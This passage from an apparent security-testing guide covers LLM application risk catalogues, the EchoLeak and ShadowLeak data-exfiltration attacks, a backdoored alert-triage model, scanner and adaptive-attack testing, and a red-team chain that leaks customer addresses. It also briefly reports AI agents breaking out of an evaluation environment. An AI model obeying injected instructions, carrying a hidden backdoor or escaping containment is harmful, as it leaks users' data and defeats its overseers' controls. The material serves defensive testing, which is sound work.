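1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency
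4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption (uncontrolled use that runs up costs or stops the service)
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (faults in the kind of search index many LLM applications use)
10. Improper output handling (code that uses the model's output without checking it)

The shop's table already covers most of these. Misinformation might be new to the team. If the assistant invents a 90-day returns policy, the shop could lose money even without an attacker, so that risk belongs with the use-case tests.

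Practitioners' views account for 75% of the list's ranking and a set of 6,639 recorded incidents for the other 25%, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* by the software company Superblocks. Coker reports that prompt injection would not make the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but a low count could also mean that victims don't notice these attacks, or that criminals have easier ways to make money. The shop's own design, in which a stranger's email leads almost directly to a payment, is a better guide to its risks than the ranking.

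OWASP has a separate Top 10 for agentic applications, in which a model plans and acts through tools with some independence. According to Superblocks, the LLM list covers a model inside an application, and risks move to the agentic list once the model has tools, memory and autonomous consequences. The lists overlap, since excessive agency is on the LLM list but concerns the use of tools. The support assistant, which can issue refunds, falls under both. The OWASP GenAI Security Project also publishes *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, a guide organised around threat models, which may suit a team at this stage better than a ranking.

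MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue run by the American non-profit MITRE, groups attack techniques by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage, such as gaining access or extracting data. This helps a team see how small weaknesses combine and gives testers a common vocabulary for their reports.

The NIST taxonomy of attacks is the most academic of the four. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by type of machine learning, by stage of the life cycle, and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Capabilities and knowledge are useful in a threat model because "a stranger who can send email but can't see the system prompt" is a clearer description than "a hacker". They published a new draft on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. In its announcement, NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems, and the draft has a separate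 index for these attacks.

The draft's abstract uses "SI systems", for "super intelligence", where the previous edition (NIST, 2025) used "AI systems". This could mislead a team with an ordinary chatbot into thinking that the draft is about something else, but the rest of the abstract is nearly identical and the keywords still include chatbots and large language models. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last modified on 30 September 2026, also uses the new term. The draft is numbered SP 2400-102, while earlier editions were in the AI 100-2 series.

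A team doesn't have to work through all four catalogues. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, released in September 2026, maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS and NIST's. The shop could start with the two OWASP lists and look up the rest when a customer or an auditor asks, but no catalogue will list its gift-message field.

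### Independent design review

Task PW.2.1 of the NIST profile, rated High, calls for a qualified person who had no part in the design to review it against the security requirements and identified risks. An outsider is more likely to question what the designers took for granted. The profile also calls for automated processes that check the design. It adds no AI-specific advice for this task, so a team has to work out for itself how to review a design built around a model.

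A reviewer can take each requirement in the table and ask which component enforces it. If the only enforcement is a line in the system prompt telling the model not to discuss other people's orders, the requirement isn't reliably enforced and the design isn't ready. The reviewer can then assume that the model does whatever an attacker wants, and trace what the rest of the system would still prevent. OWASP's advice to designers, as Coker reports it, is based on the same assumption, as is David C's.

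A script can compare the tools and permissions in the assistant's configuration with those in the threat model, and block the build if it finds any that the threat model doesn't list. The script can't determine whether a new tool is dangerous, but it ensures that a developer can't, for example, connect the assistant to the customer database without someone reviewing the change.

### EchoLeak and the question that would have exposed it

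Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025 researchers at the company Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak those files by sending one email. The flaw became known as EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the data moved:

1. An outsider sends an employee an email with instructions to the model, worded like ordinary business text.
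2. The employee later asks Copilot a question. Copilot retrieves the email and puts it in the prompt with confidential material from inside the company.
3. The model follows the email's instructions and includes an image in its answer. The web address of the image contains some of the confidential material.
4. The employee's program tries to load the image automatically, and the request carries the material to the attacker's server.

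The employee doesn't have to click anything, and the attacker never has access to Copilot. Microsoft had put three safeguards on this path, and the attack got past each one. The email's wording avoided a classifier that looked for injected instructions. The answer used a link style that the link filter didn't recognise. The program loaded images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch other addresses on request, and that service passed the data along.

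Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the details became public on 11 June, and reported no known attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Researchers showed that prompt injection could exploit the flaw to steal data from a production system. Without a known attack, it is less accurate to call this, as Reddy and Gujral do, the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in such a system.

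The danger is easier to see in hindsight, but a reviewer could have found it on a diagram by asking where the model's answer could send data if the model followed instructions in the least trusted text in its prompt. Confidential files and emails from strangers went into the same prompt, and the answer went to a program that contacted other computers automatically. Microsoft had evidently seen some of this risk, since it built safeguards. But the classifier and the link filter had to recognise bad content, and the list of approved domains was only as safe as the services on it. Asking whether any approved service would forward a request elsewhere might have exposed the last gap.

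Reddy and Gujral's first remedy is to keep outside emails strictly separate from internal documents in the prompt. They suggest tagging outside text and telling the model never to follow instructions in it, but this still relies on the model following that instruction. Leaving out outside emails would be safer, but an assistant that can't read a customer's email next to the contract it refers to is much less useful. Blocking all outside images in answers would inconvenience users little and would have blocked this route.

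It would not have closed every route. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to a user's Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email told the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing it. The request came from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and security software might not detect it. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The reviewer's question covers this case too. The shop's assistant replies by email, so an attacker who gets another customer's address into the prompt may receive that address in the reply. The shop therefore needs strict limits on the order lookup as well as on where replies go.

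### Models and data from outside

In a design review, the team assumes that the parts are what their suppliers say they are. Suppose the shop downloads a small open model to use as a fraud filter, which reads incoming emails and sends suspicious ones to a person. Task PW.4.4, rated High, is to verify the model's provenance, integrity and security before using it. Provenance is where the model came from and who has changed it since. Integrity means the file is exactly the one the publisher released.

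Integrity is the easier of the two to check. A publisher can post a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, or sign the file digitally. The shop computes the hash of its own copy and compares it with the published one. A match shows that nobody tampered with the file after the publisher computed the hash, but it doesn't show whether the publisher was honest or took care with its training data.

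The file format is a separate risk. Many models come in formats based on pickle, a way of saving Python objects to disk, and a pickle file can contain instructions that the computer runs while loading it. A malicious file could steal passwords before testing begins. Newer formats such as safetensors store only the model's numbers and a description of them. The NIST profile recommends that teams consider secure formats in task PW.6.1, which it rates Low, although it rates scanning models for malware and backdoors High. A team that downloads models from strangers should probably make the format a high priority, because choosing a safer one takes almost no effort. If only a pickle file is available, the team can at least open it first on an isolated machine with no passwords.

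The shop can't inspect its main model this way because it runs on the producer's servers. The shop can record the exact version, ask the producer what it checked, and note which questions the producer didn't answer.

Data needs similar checks. The NIST profile adds a practice, PW.3, that is not in version 1.1 of the main framework. Under PW.3, teams should check data for poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before using it to train, test or fine-tune a model (fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples). They should also track where the data came from and record when its origin is unknown. If the shop fine-tunes its fraud filter on last year's emails, those from undetected fraudsters will appear in the data as emails from honest customers, and the filter will learn to treat similar emails as legitimate. The help-centre index falls outside PW.3 because the model reads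 it without training on it, but teams should still check its origin and look for tampering.

### A poisoned model in security automation

In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) tested what could happen when a team trusts a downloaded model because of its benchmark score. In their scenario, a security team uses a model to sort alerts into malicious and benign, then switches to a fine-tuned version that scores better. The maker of that version has trained it to dismiss any alert about a user called Alice.

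They wrote 1,000 artificial alerts, 850 benign and 150 malicious, each with a user's name, a short text and a label. They then wrote 200 malicious alerts about Alice, labelled them all benign, and added half of them to the first set to make a poisoned set of 1,100. They used the other half for testing. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, once on clean data and once on the poisoned set.

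| Version | Accuracy on ordinary alerts: Llama / Qwen | Alice's malicious alerts called benign: Llama / Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 18.0% / 17.3% | 0% / 0% |
| Fine-tuned on clean data | 96% / 86% | 20% / 71% |
| Fine-tuned on poisoned data | 82.7% / 82.7% | 100% / 100% |

The poisoned Llama missed every attack involving Alice, but its accuracy was 82.7%, compared with 18% for the original, so a team comparing the two might well adopt it. Karlsen and Eilertsen call this a perfect, reliable backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off).

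Another possible explanation is that the poisoned models called every alert benign. Oddly, two different models both scored exactly 82.7%, which is 100% minus the original Qwen's 17.3%. If the original Qwen called every alert malicious, then 17.3% of the test alerts were malicious, and a model that called every alert benign would score 82.7%. Karlsen and Eilertsen give no separate results for malicious alerts about other users, so a reader can't tell whether the models had a backdoor for Alice or had stopped detecting attacks altogether. They acknowledge that their alerts were artificial and all had the same structure.

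Under either explanation, a single accuracy figure hid a dangerous model. If most alerts are benign, a useless filter can score well by never flagging anything. The shop should measure the share of fraudulent emails its filter catches, as well as its overall accuracy. That check would expose a filter that had stopped working, but it might miss a true backdoor, which affects only emails containing the trigger.

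Suppose the trigger is one surname out of 50,000, and the team tests the filter on 520 fraudulent emails, each with a different surname. There is about a 1% chance that one of them contains the trigger. Even if one does, the team will see a single missed email and probably take it for an ordinary mistake. The team can change only the name in an email and see whether the verdict changes, but it first has to guess that names matter, when the trigger could equally be a phrase or a date.

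Further training may not remove a backdoor either. Karlsen and Eilertsen cite Hubinger and colleagues, who trained backdoors into models and found that the backdoors survived standard safety training. They also cite Souly and colleagues, who found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays roughly constant as models and their training data grow. A large model may therefore still be at risk when poisoned documents are a tiny share of its training data.

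Karlsen and Eilertsen recommend choosing reputable providers, treating fine-tuned versions with extra caution, and assessing the risks before a model makes automated decisions. The shop can also limit what its fraud filter decides. If the filter can only add a human review, and an email that passes it must still meet every requirement in the refund code, a backdoor that lets an attacker past the filter doesn't help them reach another customer's order.

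## Automated attack tests in the build pipeline

By the time the support assistant runs, the shop's team has a list of requirements and some code that enforces them, and both keep changing. When a developer rewords the system prompt, adds a field to the order lookup or moves to a newer model, last week's test results apply only to the earlier version. Repeating a week of manual testing after every edit is impractical, so much of the testing has to be automated. In a note on task PW.8.1, Booth and colleagues suggest automating tests in the pipeline, where possible, as part of regression testing, which repeats old tests to catch faults that a change has introduced or brought back. They add that automated tools would ideally do the vast majority of the work of securing AI model development.

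### How a scanner works

A scanner needs attacks to send, a target to send them to, and a way to score the responses. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, describe an open-source scanner developed largely at the chipmaker NVIDIA. They modelled it on Nmap, a program that maps a network by sending messages and analysing what comes back. A garak run goes roughly like this:

1. The team picks probes. Each probe holds attacks aimed at one kind of weakness, such as instructions hidden in invisible characters, and may send thousands of prompts.
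2. Optional "buffs" alter the prompts, for example by paraphrasing them or encoding them in base64.
3. garak sends the prompts to the target and records the responses. The target can be a model or any software that takes in text and returns text.
4. Detectors score each response.
5. garak writes a full log, a shorter log of apparent failures, and a summary that can group the results by OWASP category.

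Because an LLM's output varies, the team should send each prompt several times.

To scan the whole assistant, the team has to write a small adapter that turns each prompt into an email and returns the reply. The adapter should also return any tool requests the model made. Otherwise, an attack could obtain a refund while the assistant replies "Thanks, we're looking into it", and a detector that checks only the reply would record the attack as unsuccessful.

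garak's simplest detectors search for phrases. One looks for "successfully jailbroken" and similar words after a prompt designed to produce them. Derczynski and colleagues point out that a detector like this finds a single known problem and doesn't generalise to new ones. It can also raise false alarms, for example when a model refuses with the words "I can't enter Developer Mode". garak therefore also uses trained classifiers, for toxic text among other things. Many other systems use a judge, which is a second LLM with instructions for scoring the responses. According to Purpura and colleagues, classifiers often need training data for the particular harm and struggle with new kinds, while a judge is easy to set up.

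Many of garak's probes follow a fixed plan, which Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge can make an audit brittle. An adaptive attacker changes its plan in response to the target. Usually, one LLM writes an attack, a judge scores the target's response, and the first LLM revises the attack and tries again. garak includes a module that does this with a model fine-tuned on conversations that led other models to fail. Some adaptive attacks span a whole conversation. Crescendo, for example, starts with innocent questions and builds on the target's own answers. An attacker using this method against the shop could send four friendly emails about a kettle, then ask for money in a fifth.

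### Choosing a tool

garak's ready-made probes suit a team that wants a quick first look at a model. Aracan (2026), in *Red team your AI model with garak*, a tutorial for Red Hat's developers, presents it as a way to test a model on hardware the team already owns. PyRIT, an open-source framework from Microsoft, is more of a kit for people who want to script their own attacks, including long conversations. promptfoo reads a configuration file that lists test inputs and the checks each output must pass, so it fits easily into a pipeline. The three overlap a good deal. A small team could reasonably keep its own saved attacks in promptfoo, run garak now and then for attacks it hasn't thought of, and leave PyRIT until it has someone with time to write code for it.

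Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, compared the adaptive attacker in Prompt Siren, a newer research tool from Facebook Research, with one they had built at Google DeepMind. Both attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash, with its surrounding defences switched on, in 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents with tools encounter injected instructions. With a limit of 25 queries, Prompt Siren succeeded in 2 scenarios and the DeepMind attacker in 6. A team relying on Prompt Siren alone would have missed at least four scenarios in which an injection could work.

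A team can run a more relevant comparison by testing each tool on a deliberately weakened copy of its own assistant, with the order check switched off and a fake password in the system prompt, and counting how many of these flaws the tool finds. If a tool can't get a refund out of the weakened copy, its failure to get one out of the real assistant is little evidence that the assistant is secure.

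*RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, describes an example of this problem. An automated attacker was tested on the defence, but it never improved because it received no signal for telling better attacks from worse ones. The result could easily have been reported as an attack success rate of zero, but the paper does not count the failed run as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

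### Which tests run when

Tests with a definite answer can run on every commit. Tests that call the real model are slower, cost money and give varying results, so most of them are better run overnight.

| When | What runs | Rough duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each commit | Unit and integration tests with a stand-in for the model; the check for tools that the threat model doesn't list | Minutes |
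| Each night | Saved attacks against the real model, each repeated many times; a scanner's fixed probes | Hours |
| Each release candidate | All of the above on the exact version due for release; an adaptive attacker with a large budget | A day or more |

Tests that use a stand-in for the model can't show the effect of changing the system prompt or the model version. When a commit changes either one, the pipeline can also send a few dozen saved attacks to the real model before it accepts the change.

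The nightly run is affordable for most teams. If the shop sends each of 40 saved attacks 25 times, the run uses 1,000 emails. An email that leads to an order lookup and a refund takes three model calls, so the run needs up to 3,000 calls. At a penny per email, it costs £10 a night.

Random results are a bigger problem than cost. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time and the pipeline sends it 50 times on every commit. At least one attempt will succeed on about 39% of commits, including those that only fix a spelling mistake. Developers will learn to rerun the test until it passes. It is better to run such tests nightly, report the number of successful attacks, and have a person review the trend.

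A team also has to decide what its saved attacks should cover. Programmers measure how many of the possible paths through ordinary code their tests exercise, but Ma and colleagues argue that this measure means little inside a model. They suggest building test prompts from combinations of task type, language style and complexity, and checking that every combination has some tests. The shop could adapt this by combining the attacker's goals from its threat model with the places where text enters the system. The team could then write tests for any combination that has none, such as obtaining another customer's address through a gift message.

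### Turning a finding into a regression test

Suppose a tester gets a refund with the email from the earlier example, which uses white text on a white background to hide an instruction to approve the refund. A developer adds the missing check to the refund code, and the email no longer works. The team then writes two tests, one for each weakness the attack exposed. The assistant followed the hidden instruction, and the refund code lacked a check that would have stopped the refund.

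The first test covers the code by replacing the model with a stand-in that always requests the refund the tester obtained. The test fails if the payment system receives the request. Its result is the same every time for the same code, so it can run on every commit.

The second test measures how often the model follows hidden text. The team saves the exact email with the model version and settings, then writes perhaps 20 variations with different wording, languages and hiding places. The nightly run sends them all and records how often the model requests the refund, even though the code now blocks every request. A jump from 2% to 40% after a change to the system prompt would matter because the check in the code would then be the only thing preventing the refunds.

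Both tests check what the system did, such as whether a refund request reached the payment system. This is more reliable than judging the assistant's reply, and it still works when someone changes its tone.

Saved attacks lose some of their value once developers start working to pass them. If a developer adds "ignore white text" to the system prompt, the saved emails with instructions in white text may stop working, while an instruction in tiny grey text still gets through. The team can hide some of the variations from developers and use them only on release candidates. If a prompt blocks 95% of the visible attacks but only 60% of the hidden ones, it has mostly been fitted to the visible ones.

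### Counting successes

An attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve their goal, for a stated set of attacks and number of attempts. Kaur's formula gives the chance of a clean run as (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the success rate and n is the number of attempts. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the success rate of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A clean run of 300 emails therefore gives an upper bound of about 1%, and lowering it to about 0.1% takes a clean run of 3,000.

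If 1% of attack emails succeed, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. The shop could pass a test in which all 300 attack emails fail and still be more likely than not to lose money to the first attacker who sends 100.

Small counts are also easy to overinterpret. If 3 of the 300 emails work, the estimated success rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%, so the assistant may be no worse even if 6 work the following night.

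All of these figures assume that the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success each time, which is often untrue in practice. Suppose one of 100 emails always works and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%, but picking one email at random and sending it 100 times gives only a 1% chance of any success, instead of the 63% expected from independent attempts. Sending each email once would certainly find the one that works. Repeating an attack measures how reliable it is, but finding out how many kinds of attack work requires trying different ones.

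The same problem affects the upper bound. If the team sends 30 emails 10 times each and no attack succeeds, it has 300 clean results. But if each email either always works or never does, these amount to only 30 observations, and the bound is about 10%, not 1%. Real attacks fall between 30 and 300 independent observations, so the team should report both the number of distinct attacks and the number of repeats. It should also check that no part of the system returns cached responses to repeated prompts, since the repeats would then add no information.

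Attackers who learn from their failures violate the assumption in a different way. Their 100th email is more likely to succeed than their first, so the formula understates their chances.

A success rate also means little without the number of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examines a study that reported 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. The 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each harmful request, while the 31% came from a single response to each. A request that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the two figures can't show which method is better.

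Repeated tries have a large effect even without a jailbreak. The same researchers sent a small Llama 2 model 160 plain, forbidden requests written by another team. They sampled 50 responses to each with the randomness turned up, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The other team had reported 31% for single tries, though with a different judge. If the shop compares two versions of its assistant, it should use the same attacks, number of tries and settings for both.

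### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

When a test checks the payment system's records, its score is about as reliable as that of any other software test. Some attack goals, such as getting the assistant to promise something the shop doesn't offer, need a judge. Judges miss some successful attacks and flag some failed ones. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it flags.

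If p is the true success rate, the judge will flag a share q = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) of the responses. Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The team estimates the two rates by having people label a sample of responses and comparing their labels with the judge's.

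*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that its automated evaluator had a false positive rate of 2.3% and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks when checked against 600 responses labelled by researchers. The responses were to requests about subjects such as explosives and biology. Suppose the shop's judge is equally accurate and the team runs 1,000 attacks.

| Responses the judge flags | Raw rate | Corrected rate |
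| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 40% | 50.9% |
| 100 | 10% | 10.4% |
| 30 | 3% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 2% | Below zero, so treat as zero |

The raw rate is roughly accurate when it is near 9%. Above that, the judge misses more real successes than it raises false alarms, so the true rate is higher than the raw one. Below it, most flags may be wrong. In the case with 30 flags, the formula implies about 9 real successes, of which the judge caught 7, and 23 false alarms. A corrected rate of zero means only that any real successes are too rare for this judge to measure, so it doesn't show that the assistant is safe.

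When the true rate is low, the formula's result also depends heavily on the estimated false positive rate. If that were 1% instead of 2.3%, the same 30 flags would imply a true rate of about 2.7%, nearly three times as high. Security teams usually hope for low rates, so they will often have this problem. Having someone read all 30 flagged responses and a random sample of the other 970 would be better than relying on the formula.

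The labelled sample also adds uncertainty. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a fairly poor judge with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30% flags 30% of responses. Even with unlimited test responses, the team would need about 200 labelled ones to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points.

A judge's error rates also vary with the material. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the false positive rate was 7.6% for chemical threats and under 3% for every other subject, while the share of jailbreaks the judge missed ranged from 11.4% for cyberattacks to 33% for biology. *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

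*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises researchers to justify using the same judge error rates for several models. If the shop changes its model, it needs to label a new sample of responses before comparing the new figures with the old.

The choice of judge matters as well. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six common judges against human labels. On a set of 330 responses, 73 of them real jailbreaks, the judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark was 85.5% accurate, but its precision was only 64.7%, so more than a third of the responses it flagged were not real jailbreaks.

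The best of the six, JADES, breaks each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. It had a false positive rate of 3.9% on this set and 5.8% on another, though the researchers who created JADES also created the second set. Mu thinks the added structure helps. The shop could try this by asking its judge "Does the reply promise a refund?" and "Does the reply state a deadline other than 30 days?" instead of "Did the attack succeed?"

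### What fixed attacks miss

A fixed set of attacks can't adapt to the defences it is used to test. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Their team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

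For each defence, the researchers chose the attack method they thought most likely to work. Some attacks used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to write better attacks. Others used a search that kept the most successful attacks and had an LLM vary them. Others used mathematical optimisation on models whose internals the researchers could see, and some came from human attackers. The researchers checked every reported success by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to fool the judge instead of the target.

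The table gives one example from each of the four kinds of defence.

| Kind of defence | Example | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions in the prompt | Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign trains a model on examples of injections | 96% |
| Filters | PIGuard classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
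| Hidden checks | MELON runs the model again on a harmless task and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. One attack that beat Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a step the system had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this, because the model still appears to be working on that request. Against the shop, an email using this attack might claim the assistant has to issue a refund before it can open the customer's order.

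These percentages don't predict what would happen to the shop. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous computing power, and gave those attacking filters the filter's confidence score, which an outsider with an email account would not see. They also tested different defences on different benchmarks, so the figures can't be used to rank them. But a defence can clearly have a 1% attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks and still offer almost no protection against someone who keeps trying. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can never prove a defence robust, only show that determined attempts to break it failed.

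Several studies from 2026 also found that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, but with smaller gaps. In *AutoDojo* (2026), PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on a small OpenAI model, but 28% of adaptive attacks got through. Nasr and colleagues measured 71% for the same filter, so the result depends heavily on the attacker and the model behind the filter. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the highest attack success rate on a small open model, averaged across several defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On another small model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

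According to Kurakin and colleagues, newer models resist fixed attacks so well that these tests no longer show which models are more resistant. They therefore wrote 100 new scenarios in which an agent with tools carries out a routine task and the attacker tries to make it use an unrelated tool, for example to log someone's blood pressure while it books a tutoring session. These goals are deliberately harmless, because a model might refuse an obviously malicious action even if it was vulnerable to the injection. A refund has the same property, since it is an ordinary action for the assistant and the request doesn't look like an attack.

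Kurakin and colleagues attacked models with 16 AI agents in eight teams, which shared notes and copied each other's best attempts, with up to 320 tries per scenario. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, held out in 87 of the 100 scenarios for the first 150 tries and in 66 for all 320. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each held out in only one scenario. The models were tested without the filters and other safeguards that normally surround them, so a finished product might do better.

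The choice of attacker made a large difference. When Gemini 4 Argon was both attacker and target, the attack succeeded in 13 of 100 scenarios within 150 tries. When any of three older Gemini models attacked the same target, it failed in all 100. A team that saves money by attacking this year's model with last year's could therefore get a perfect score that may reflect a weak attacker more than a secure target. The test record should state which model ran the attack and how many tries it had. It shouldn't include a 3/n bound, because adaptive attempts aren't independent.

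*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine sets of defences by hiding secrets in a model's instructions and running more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a filter in the application's code, which checked each response before delivery and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. *AutoDojo* also found that some system-level defences gave real protection.

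This is consistent with the case for enforcing requirements in code, although an output filter works best when the developers know exactly what to block. The shop can list the passwords to block, but not every false promise the assistant might make.

Adaptive attacks are too slow and expensive to run on every commit. At 320 tries per goal, testing ten goals would take up to 3,200 emails, which is reasonable for a release candidate. Any successful attack then goes into the saved set for the nightly run.

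### Keeping the tests away from real customers

An attack test can do real damage if it runs against the live system. If the nightly run did so and 1% of its 1,000 emails obtained a £50 refund, the shop would pay out £500 a night. Booth and colleagues call for teams to separate and protect each environment involved in development under task PO.5.1, which they rate High. They also recommend keeping sensitive data, including data from the live system, only in approved places.

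The shop's test environment should run the same code as the live assistant, with the same refund checks, but with different things at the edges. The refund code sends its final request to a stand-in that records the request and pays nothing. All outgoing email lands in a single test inbox, whatever the address on it. The database holds invented customers with addresses that appear nowhere else, so a simple text search of the replies will catch most leaks. (It will miss an address that the model has spelled backwards or encoded, so a few tests should look for that.)

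The test environment needs its own API key for the model provider's service, with a spending limit, and should not contain passwords that work on live systems. It should block all network traffic except to the addresses it needs. To test an attack like EchoLeak, which sends data out through an image link, the team can set up a server inside the environment to receive the request. The team can then check whether the attack works while keeping the data off the internet.

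After each run, the pipeline should delete the environment and build a new one. Otherwise, a comment planted in the help-centre index during one run could affect the results of the next, and nobody would know which attack had caused them.

Isolation matters more when the attacker is an AI agent instructed to break into systems. In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation broke out of the environment meant to contain them. In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The advice is mainly for companies whose agents work on long tasks with little supervision, but the agencies say it may also apply to those who deploy such agents.

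NIST, NSA and CISA advise giving an agent only the access it needs for its task, using each piece of infrastructure once where possible, and limiting communication between agents to intended channels. Network access should go through a monitored gateway, with a strict list of permitted addresses where possible. The organisation should tell agents clearly what is in scope and be able to shut them down quickly. The agencies also tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup. They advise using AI systems for red teaming only where actions outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems.

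The shop runs a much smaller operation, and a scanner that sends fixed prompts poses little risk of this kind. An adaptive attacker that can run code or browse the web poses more. The attacker only needs to send emails to the test inbox and read the results, so the team should give it only those two functions. The team should also keep the off switch outside the test environment, where the attacker can't reach it.

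## Penetration testing and red teaming by people

Automated tests attack the support assistant through the routes the team has set up for them. A human tester can notice other routes and judge whether they lead to anything that matters to the shop. Penetration testing, which looks for as many vulnerabilities as possible, and red teaming, which pursues a single goal, both rely on these abilities and cost far more than a nightly scan.

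### Planning, reconnaissance and mapping

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, sets out a method with eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. Most of these will be familiar to professional website testers. The security company NeuralTrust (2026), which contributed to the manual, described the phases in July, when the draft was open for comment. The shop's two testers could complete the first six phases in their five days and write the report afterwards.

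In the planning phase, the shop and the testers agree on objectives, skills and rules of engagement. The shop already has a page with the scope and what counts as success. It should add whom to phone if something breaks, what to do if real customer data turns up, and whether the model provider's terms allow attack traffic. It also helps to settle borderline cases early, such as whether a refund that the assistant promises but never pays counts as a success for the attacker. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, a guide from Scale AI (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), points out that reviewers without written scoring rules may reach different verdicts on the same exchange.

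Reconnaissance means learning how the system behaves. NeuralTrust gives the example of working out which family of models a product uses from the way it refuses unsafe requests. The shop can tell its testers which family it uses, but they learn other things by using the product. They place a few orders, send some ordinary emails, and notice that order numbers go up by one each time.

Next, the testers map every point where someone can reach or influence the system, along with its trust boundaries, data flows and guardrails. It is better to draw this map independently and then compare it with the shop's threat model, because the differences show where the finished system has drifted from the design. In this example, they find two tools that handle orders. The lookup tool returns only orders on the sender's account, as the threat model requires. The refund tool takes an order number, pays the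 refund and returns a receipt with the customer's name and delivery address. The code then adds the receipt to the prompt. The threat model doesn't mention receipts because a developer added them later to make the replies friendlier.

### Joining a model weakness to an ordinary flaw

In the exploitation phase, the testers follow up two leads. The first is that the model normally looks up an order before it requests a refund, but when given a plausible story it sometimes skips the lookup and uses whatever order number the email contains. This would be harmless if the refund tool rejected other people's orders.

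The second lead is an ordinary authorisation flaw. The refund tool checks that an order still qualifies for a refund, but not whose order it is. Its developer assumed the model would pass it only orders from the lookup tool. Customers can't call the refund tool directly, so a tester looking only at the ordinary code might rate this flaw as minor.

The two weaknesses are serious in combination. A tester writes from her own account with a suitable story and gives the order number just below her own. The model requests the refund, the code pays it, and the receipt goes into the prompt. The reply then confirms the refund and includes the other customer's name and address. The tester gains no money, since refunds go to the card that paid for the order, but she now has a stranger's personal data. (In the test environment the stranger is an invented customer and the payment goes to a stand-in.)

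The pipeline tests had missed this. The integration test requested a refund on somebody else's £5,000 order, but the code rejected it because of the amount, so the test passed without checking ownership. The nightly run searches replies for leaked addresses, but none of its saved emails included a valid order number from another account.

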